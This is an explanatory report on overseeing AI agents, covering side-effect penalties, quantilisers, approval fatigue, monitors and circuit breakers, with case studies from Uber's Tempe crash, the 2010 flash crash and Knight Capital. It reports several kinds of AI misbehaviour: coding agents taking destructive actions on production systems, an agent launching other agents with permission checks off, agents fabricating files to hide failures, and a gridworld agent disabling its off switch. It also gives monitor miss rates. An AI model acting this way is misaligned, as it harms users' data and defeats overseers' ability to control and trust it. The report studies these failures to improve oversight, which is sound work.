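Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state of the world, and $s'$ is a *baseline* state. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent may break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase rather than knock it over.

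A simple choice for $d$ is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\{0,\;R(s'\to x)-R(s\to x)\}.$$

The sum runs over all $N$ possible states $x$, and $R(s\to x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

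Take a drive with three files, each either present or deleted, which makes eight possible states.

| What the agent does | States still reachable | Simple penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves files to a recycle bin | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently deletes one file | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permanently deletes two files | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Permanently deletes all three | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The new penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. On a bigger drive, the twentieth deletion would add only about a millionth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the states people value most, which requires someone to specify those states.

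*Attainable utility preservation* measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most it could still achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

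$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|.$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}},$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is the total the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals by doing nothing now.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent waits, and breaking a vase would cut one of them to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 30, so with $\lambda=0.67$, the researchers' usual setting, breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by about 0.13. If finishing the task earns 1, the agent will take any detour around the vase that lowers its reward by less than that.

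The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. Their explanation is that big disruptions interfere with almost any goal, including the one the designers failed to specify.

### How the choice of baseline goes wrong

Both groups tested their penalties in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Much of what they learned was about the baseline.

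Using the starting state as the baseline makes the agent resist every change, whoever causes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted removes that fault, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break.

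*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removed both faults. But it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Simulating both futures some way ahead fixes this, but requires a good model of the world. Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

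Turner and colleagues' full method got the best result in all five of their tests, which included whether an agent would avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. Relative reachability failed two of the tests. It penalises only lost options, and an agent loses none by disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues' method also penalises gains, so avoiding shutdown is heavily penalised, although a simpler version that did not look ahead still disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hold an agent back from improvements that people would welcome.

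The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. With a small $\lambda$ the side effects returned, and with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished its task. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a company's computer system.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. Several weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each proposed action against a cautious default such as deferring to a person. The penalty gets stronger after a harmful outcome and weaker after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. This suits small, frequent harms, but it offers little protection when the first harmful outcome is the loss of the only database.

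### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* limits how far an agent strays from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the paper in *New paper* (2015). The method needs a *trusted distribution*, for instance the actions that careful employees take and how often they take each one. The agent ranks these actions by how well they meet its objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often the employees take it.

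If $q$ is 1%, the agent discards 99% of the distribution, so each remaining action becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. Writing $p(a)$ for the trusted probability of an action and $P_q(a)$ for the quantiliser's,

$$P_q(a)\le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding over all actions gives

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

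A quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most the trusted distribution's expected harm divided by $q$. If employees do serious harm in 1 action in 10,000, a quantiliser with $q=1\%$ does it in at most 1 in 100. The rate is that high only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%, in which case an ordinary optimiser might choose a harmful action every time.

The bound's main attraction is that it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A company that has an agent draft $n$ independent answers and keeps the best gets a similar guarantee, because no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single draft. But the bound gives no protection against common faults. If employees skip a safety check 5% of the time, a quantiliser modelled on their behaviour with $q=1\%$ may always skip it.

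Somebody also has to supply the trusted distribution and choose $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering $q$ is tempting because it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, describes choosing both the distribution and $q$ as difficult.

Long chains of actions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose employees delete an old backup on one day in 1,000 and, independently, the live data on one day in 1,000, so they do both on one day in a million. A quantiliser that picks each action separately with $q=1\%$ could do each on one day in ten and both on one day in 100, which is 10,000 times as often. Over $n$ actions the factor can reach $(1/q)^n$. Quantilising whole plans would keep the factor at $1/q$, but the trusted distribution must then consist of complete plans, and few companies have records of people doing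 a 1,900-step task in many different ways.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences by assuming that the harms of the individual steps add up. This excludes the backup example, where the harm comes from the combination of steps. Even when the assumption holds, a hundred independent steps, each with a 1-in-100 chance of harm, have a 63% chance of at least one harmful result.

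*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using recordings of people's play as the trusted distribution. In all three, ordinary optimisers gamed the objective and did worse on the true goal than quantilisers. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. So far, the case for quantilisers rests more on mathematics than on experimental results.

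### How often coding agents do destructive things

Developers mostly rely on training to make today's agents careful, and their system cards include some measurements of how careful the agents are. One of Anthropic's tests checks for destructive actions on production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS case) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In a harder test, researchers replayed coding sessions with the beginning of the model's next response already written. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18 to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%.

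OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in actual use, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

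These tests differ too much to rank the companies, and they put models in tempting situations that may be rare at work. Still, the improvement between generations is large. The remaining failures can still matter at scale. An agent that fails in 0.8% of such situations has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 500 of them.

Monitoring of actual use gives much lower rates. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports one kind of violation in fewer than 0.01% of monitored *completions* (single model responses). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, explains that the model had launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. At that rate, a company whose agents produce 100,000 completions a day could see up to ten such cases daily. The service that holds the data should enforce limits itself, since these cases show that an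 agent may be able to switch off a check that runs on its own side.

### Bad access management or bad AI behaviour?

People who examine these incidents disagree about what went wrong. Writing about PocketOS, Bedell stresses access, saying that a customer gave a "rogue" AI a key to everything. Grigorev similarly wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and delegated commands he should have kept for himself. On this view, an agent is one more unreliable program, and a buggy script with the same key could have done the same damage. TechTarget also notes that several of the escapes from test systems in the summer of 2026 began with an opening that somebody had left by mistake.

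The opposing view is that a competent employee who found such a key would not have used it. Cursor's agent had a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, though the wording it quoted was about the version-control program Git rather than cloud storage. Anthropic gives more direct evidence about behaviour in its system card for Mythos 5, where it writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that studies of its internal workings indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. David Gerard, a critic of the AI industry, told Chandler that the trouble is inherent in language models and that developers add guardrails only afterwards. Chandler also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026.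 Without knowing how many times the systems were used, we can't tell from that count how likely such behaviour is.

At PocketOS, either a narrower key or a more careful agent would have prevented the deletion, so both sides have identified a real cause. Access is the better place for an overseer to start, because she can withdraw a permission today, and a command that the service refuses does no harm however often the agent tries it. But an agent that searches for keys turns small lapses in access management into large ones, so how strict the access rules must be depends partly on how the agent behaves.

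Withdrawing permissions also has a limit, because an agent whose job is to clean up a live database must be able to delete things from it. An access key restricted to that database can keep the agent out of every other one, and a delay can make its deletions reversible for a while, but neither stops the agent from mistaking the only copy of a record for a duplicate.

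## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A person may be able to distinguish a duplicate record from the only copy, which no access rule can do. The overseer of an agent that tidies a customer database can therefore require a person's approval for some of its actions. Choosing these actions is difficult, because people who have to approve many actions make poor decisions.

### What an approver needs

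Suppose the agent requests approval to delete 400 records it has classed as duplicates. The approver needs to see the pairs of records as evidence, not just the number of deletions. She needs time, because checking the pairs at ten seconds each takes more than an hour. She needs the competence to recognise that a father and son can share a name and address, and the authority to refuse even when the project is late. Her refusal must also change the outcome, which it can't do if the agent has already deleted half the records or will try another way to delete them.

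The evidence an approver sees is often the weak part of the process, because the agent usually writes the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files. An approver who reads only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice such concealment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker for the company's coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the rest, including the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision. In tests, the checker did worse when Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the results of its commands. A human approver would probably also decide better by looking at the command and what it will change before reading the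 agent's explanation.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor supervisors of machines, drawing mainly on chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including the emergencies. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job without the daily practice that made it manageable.

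Manual skills and knowledge both fade when people rarely use them. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Watching more closely isn't a practical solution, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

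Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, nobody can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She thought failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

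Later researchers named two habits that make a person's approval less reliable. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An approver with this bias reads the request but agrees to it too easily. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to watch a system too little because it rarely fails, and a complacent approver hardly reads the request.

### The crash in Tempe

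On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

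| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
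| 0.02 | | Starts to steer; the car is doing 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. They expected the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

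The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That margin is thin, because people took 2.72 seconds on average to take over in the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. The operator had about one second, because she had been looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

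The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's managers seldom looked at the video from the cameras facing operators, yet in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

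Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. In the simulations, its braking avoided the collision 17 times and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph the other three times. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking on, put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

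### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while monitoring an agent that produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts. As the agent does more of the work, she also loses the knowledge she needs to recognise when a shortcut is unsafe, and a beginner may never acquire it.

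The evidence they cite is mostly indirect. An observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies linked exposure to AI to a risk of losing skill, and an experiment that measured brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Both studied people using AI to do a task, which differs from approving an agent's actions. A study of experienced developers overseeing coding agents is more relevant. It found that they treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, but it did not show that their oversight got worse over time. The claim that people get worse at overseeing agents over months is plausible, given what happened to plant operators, but it still needs a direct test.

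Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less careful. Like other proxies, approval can become a worse measure of good work when agents are trained to get it.

Some of their remedies change how the approver makes each decision. She might write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or the software might ask her what assumption her approval rests on. An agent can also finish a self-contained piece of work and present all its changes together, so that she can judge them as a whole. Other remedies are for managers, who can provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise regularly without the agent, and bar them from approving work that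 benefits them. Managers can also plant known errors among the requests and count how many the approver catches. Mitchell and colleagues point out that measures such as breaks and planted errors keep working even after an approver's judgement has deteriorated. They concede that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on the agent.

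Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a result for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise one step of a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argue that explanations can be wrong or lead readers to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface makes up for an overlong shift.

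The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned that nobody needs to watch them. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents trained on people's preferences pick up the weaknesses in those people's judgement. A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. As agents make fewer mistakes, each approval prevents less harm on average, so the number of approvals should fall, even if it never reaches zero.

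### How often people approve, and what they miss

People who approve an agent's requests develop approval fatigue because nearly all the requests are harmless. This happens even though the agent stops and waits for them, which should make the task easier than watching a road. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the tool's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of the commands were safe.

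In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

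Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Having such a tester review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

These numbers come from a company that was announcing that the automated check would replace most permission requests. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and someone guarding her firm's only database would probably be more careful. On another test, an earlier version of the check did worse, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed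 code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the program's shared history.

A person has an advantage in spotting misread instructions, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People seem to consider some requests for approval more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. They may reject many of those plans over taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that they read them.

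Too many approval requests can also lead users to remove human approval entirely. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

### What an inattentive approver is worth

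The earlier example of when an agent should ask, with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50, assumed a perfect reviewer. Acting at once was worth 4 on average and asking was worth 9. If the reviewer catches a bad action with probability $p$ and never refuses a good one, asking is worth

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50\times(1-p)=4+5p.$$

If asking a reviewer who catches every bad action adds 5, asking one who catches one in five adds 1. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, asking would add about 0.85 early in a session and 0.25 after 50 requests. If the time and annoyance of each question subtract 0.5, only the early question is worth asking, even though the action is equally dangerous both times.

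The share of mistakes an approver catches depends partly on how many actions she has to review, so requiring fewer approvals can give more protection. As an invented example, suppose the agent that tidies the customer database takes 345 actions a day, five of which are permanent deletions. Its approver might catch 5% of mistakes if she has to approve every action, but half of them if she sees only the deletions.

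| Action | Number a day | Chance of a mistake | Damage per mistake | Harm prevented daily: approving everything | Harm prevented daily: approving deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an address | 300 | 1% | $2 | $0.30 | $0 |
| Merge two records, with an undo | 40 | 5% | $10 | $1 | $0 |
| Delete a record permanently | 5 | 2% | $2,000 | $10 | $100 |
| **Total** | 345 | | | **$11.30** | **$100** |

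If each approval takes a dollar's worth of her time, the first policy costs $345 a day to prevent $11.30 of damage, and the second costs $5 to prevent $100. Even if she caught only 17% of bad deletions, the best rate in Anthropic's experiment, the second policy's short list would still prevent $34 of damage. With catch rates of 17% for a short list and 5% for a long one, the short list prevents more harm as long as it covers more than 29% of the expected harm (5 divided by 17).

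Even when few actions need approval, approvers still need evidence to judge each request. An approver who sees five deletions a day, each described only as "duplicate record", may miss as many mistakes as they did with a longer list.

### Setting the conditions beforehand

The other 340 actions still need control, which the overseer can provide by setting conditions in advance. Baum and colleagues divide what the overseer writes into four kinds of content. For the database agent, the purpose might be one accurate record for each customer. A boundary would forbid permanent deletion without approval. A consideration, for cases the rules don't settle, might be that a leftover duplicate does less harm than a lost customer. A trigger, such as two records with different dates of birth, would require the agent to hand the matter back to the overseer.

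Inspecting the agent's work afterwards can reveal harm that approving actions one at a time would miss. In the example of the professor's correspondence, the agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a sensible reason. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern, even though she might well have approved each refusal.

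This approach also depends on an attentive person, who inspects actions only after the agent has taken them. The agent must also notice when a trigger applies, and agents that misread their situation tend to be confident in their reading. Triggers are therefore safer if ordinary software can check them, as it can with dates of birth or the number of merges in an hour, regardless of how certain the agent is.

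Baum and colleagues say that conditions set in advance complement stepping in during the work, and that the triggers link the two. They think an owner should put off using an agent for a high-risk purpose if it can't be made to follow such conditions, or if nobody can realistically read the record of what it did.

### When a required approver makes things worse

Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms in decisions about people as long as a person oversees the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that if people can't oversee the algorithm in the way the policy assumes, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its faults.

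Uber's test cars relied on a human operator to brake hard in an emergency, and the operator's presence made the lack of automatic braking look acceptable. An "approve" button can do the same for missing safeguards in the agents a company sells, since a user who clicked it appears to have accepted the risk.

Green's objection is strong against untested oversight, but weaker as a reason to remove people altogether, because removing them would not fix the algorithm and in some cases only the user knows what she wanted. A better response is to require whoever relies on an approver to show that the approver catches mistakes, and not count the approver as a safeguard until then. Complying with the law will not necessarily provide that proof. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

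### Choosing which actions to gate

The overseer can list the actions that the agent is able to take and apply these rules to each.

- Require approval if one mistake would be intolerable, nobody can reliably undo it, and the agent needs the power to do its job. If the agent doesn't need the power, take it away instead.
- Require approval for actions that reach people who never agreed to deal with the agent, such as messages, payments and publications. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves all his own coding to the automated check, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review himself before it goes out.
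- Require approval for any change to the agent's own permissions, logs or monitors, because such a change can weaken every other protection.
- Let cheap, reversible actions through, and put the effort into keeping them reversible. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside a project without any check because the project's version history can restore the old text.
- Ask only what the approver can judge. If she can't tell a good deletion from a bad one even with the records in front of her, someone else should decide or the agent should not delete.
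- Ask about the plan before work begins, when changing it is cheap, and again at the irreversible step, because the agent may have departed from the plan by then.
- Treat silence as a refusal. Where waiting would itself do damage, give the agent something safe to do in the meantime.

She should then measure how well the approvals work. The method in Anthropic's experiment also suits an office. Now and then, she can replace the text of a request with a bad one that does nothing if the approver accepts it. Small samples give only a rough answer. If an approver catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the approver's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. It is therefore best to tell staff beforehand that some requests are tests and to keep the planted errors out of the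 agent's real work.

Between tests, the overseer can look for warning signs that take less work to check. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. An approver who has stopped asking for more information before risky actions has probably stopped reviewing them. The overseer can first try a shorter list of actions that need approval, with better evidence for each request. If the approver still misses most of the planted errors, the overseer should count those actions as having no human check, and either make them reversible or withdraw the agent's power to take them.

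## Automatic stops for harm that outruns people

Some harmful actions happen too fast for an approver to see, and others get through because the approver is tired. An automatic stop has to catch both. The simplest kind is a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Financial markets have the longest record of using circuit breakers.

### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

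On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their official report at length.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The company set a program to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

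The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This is reasonable on a calm day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises in a panic as people rush to sell, so the program could sell faster just as buyers were disappearing. It completed the sale in 20 minutes. The short-term traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers could not take on nearly that much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

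By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of waiting orders would push the price too far in one jump. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a new price by auction. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

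The pause probably helped the market recover by giving buyers time to come back, though a single event can't prove this. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept running until 2:51, while the market was rising, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the seller.

Other automatic stops made things worse that afternoon. Many trading firms had their own pauses, each triggered by different signals. According to TraderPlanet's extracts from the official report, one firm's withdrawal may have little effect on the whole market, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw together. Some individual shares were left with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

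The exchange's pause applied to everyone and brought them back at the same time, while each firm's own pause protected only that firm. A company with many agents can have the same problem if its agents pause separately. If the agents that confirm bookings stop while the agents that take payments carry on, customers will pay for bookings that haven't been confirmed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

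Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

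So when the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the rest, so the function kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and could have warned them of the problem. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

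Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. The account that collected them had a limit of $2 million. At that rate the positions would have passed the limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders.

Engineers then tried to repair the fault while trading continued. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the system would have been safer, because it would have stopped the trading whether or not the engineers had diagnosed the fault correctly.

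Knight's software and the 2010 selling program were not modern AI systems. They followed fixed rules and couldn't look for another route when something blocked them. The two cases show how speed enlarges an error and how a stop can help, but not how an agent will respond to being stopped.

### New rules, and a breaker that China suspended within days

After the 2010 crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. In November 2010 it adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have automated controls that reject orders above a preset financial limit and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

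That rule already applied to Knight when it failed, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's compliance staff had listed its controls and confirmed that each worked, but they had not considered what would happen if the order-sending system itself malfunctioned. After an earlier loss of nearly $7.5 million, Knight had fixed only the fault that caused it. An overseer can make the same mistake with an agent if she tests every safeguard on her list but never asks which failures have no safeguard.

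In March 2013 the SEC proposed a further rule, Regulation SCI, on how important market participants should test, install and monitor their critical systems. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, some of the findings against Knight resemble the proposed rule's requirements.

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on January 4, 2016. A move of 5% in the main index, the CSI 300, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. It closed the market that day and again on January 7. On the second occasion, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016), the first halt began at 9:42 a.m., so trading resumed at 9:57, and the market closed for the day at around 10:00.

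China's securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the regulator said the breaker had amplified the market's swings instead of calming them.

One explanation is the *magnet effect*. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it comes, and their selling brings the halt closer. Researchers disagree about whether this happened in China. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude that the breaker failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits. Both studies rely on very little data, because the breaker was in place for four days and tripped on two of them.

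The regulator's verdict is reason enough for caution, whatever the mechanism. Closing the market for the day left people unable to sell, while the five-second pause in Chicago let them place new orders and trade again almost at once. Expecting a stop could also change behaviour in an office. If a shared daily budget halts every agent when it runs out, staff who see it running low may rush to start their own jobs and use it up sooner.

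### Monitors that judge each action

A circuit breaker only measures a quantity, so it can't distinguish a sensible deletion from a disastrous one. A monitor is meant to make that distinction. Some monitors review records afterwards, but a *blocking monitor* checks each action before it runs.

The automated check in Claude Code is a well-documented example that works in two stages. A fast filter gives only a yes or no for an action and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons about the same action and makes the final decision.

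In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the slower stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Because there were so few cases, the true value of that last figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a wrong block usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

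In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. A person reviewing the record afterwards would have been too late to prevent the losses.

Monitors do much worse when it is unclear what the user allowed. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The check missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. Some were of a kind it lets through unexamined, but it also missed about 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. This is a second-hand account of a test built to be difficult, with an older model, but it suggests that a monitor can't make up for an instruction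 that leaves the agent's authority vague.

### Which safeguards would have caught the Claude incidents

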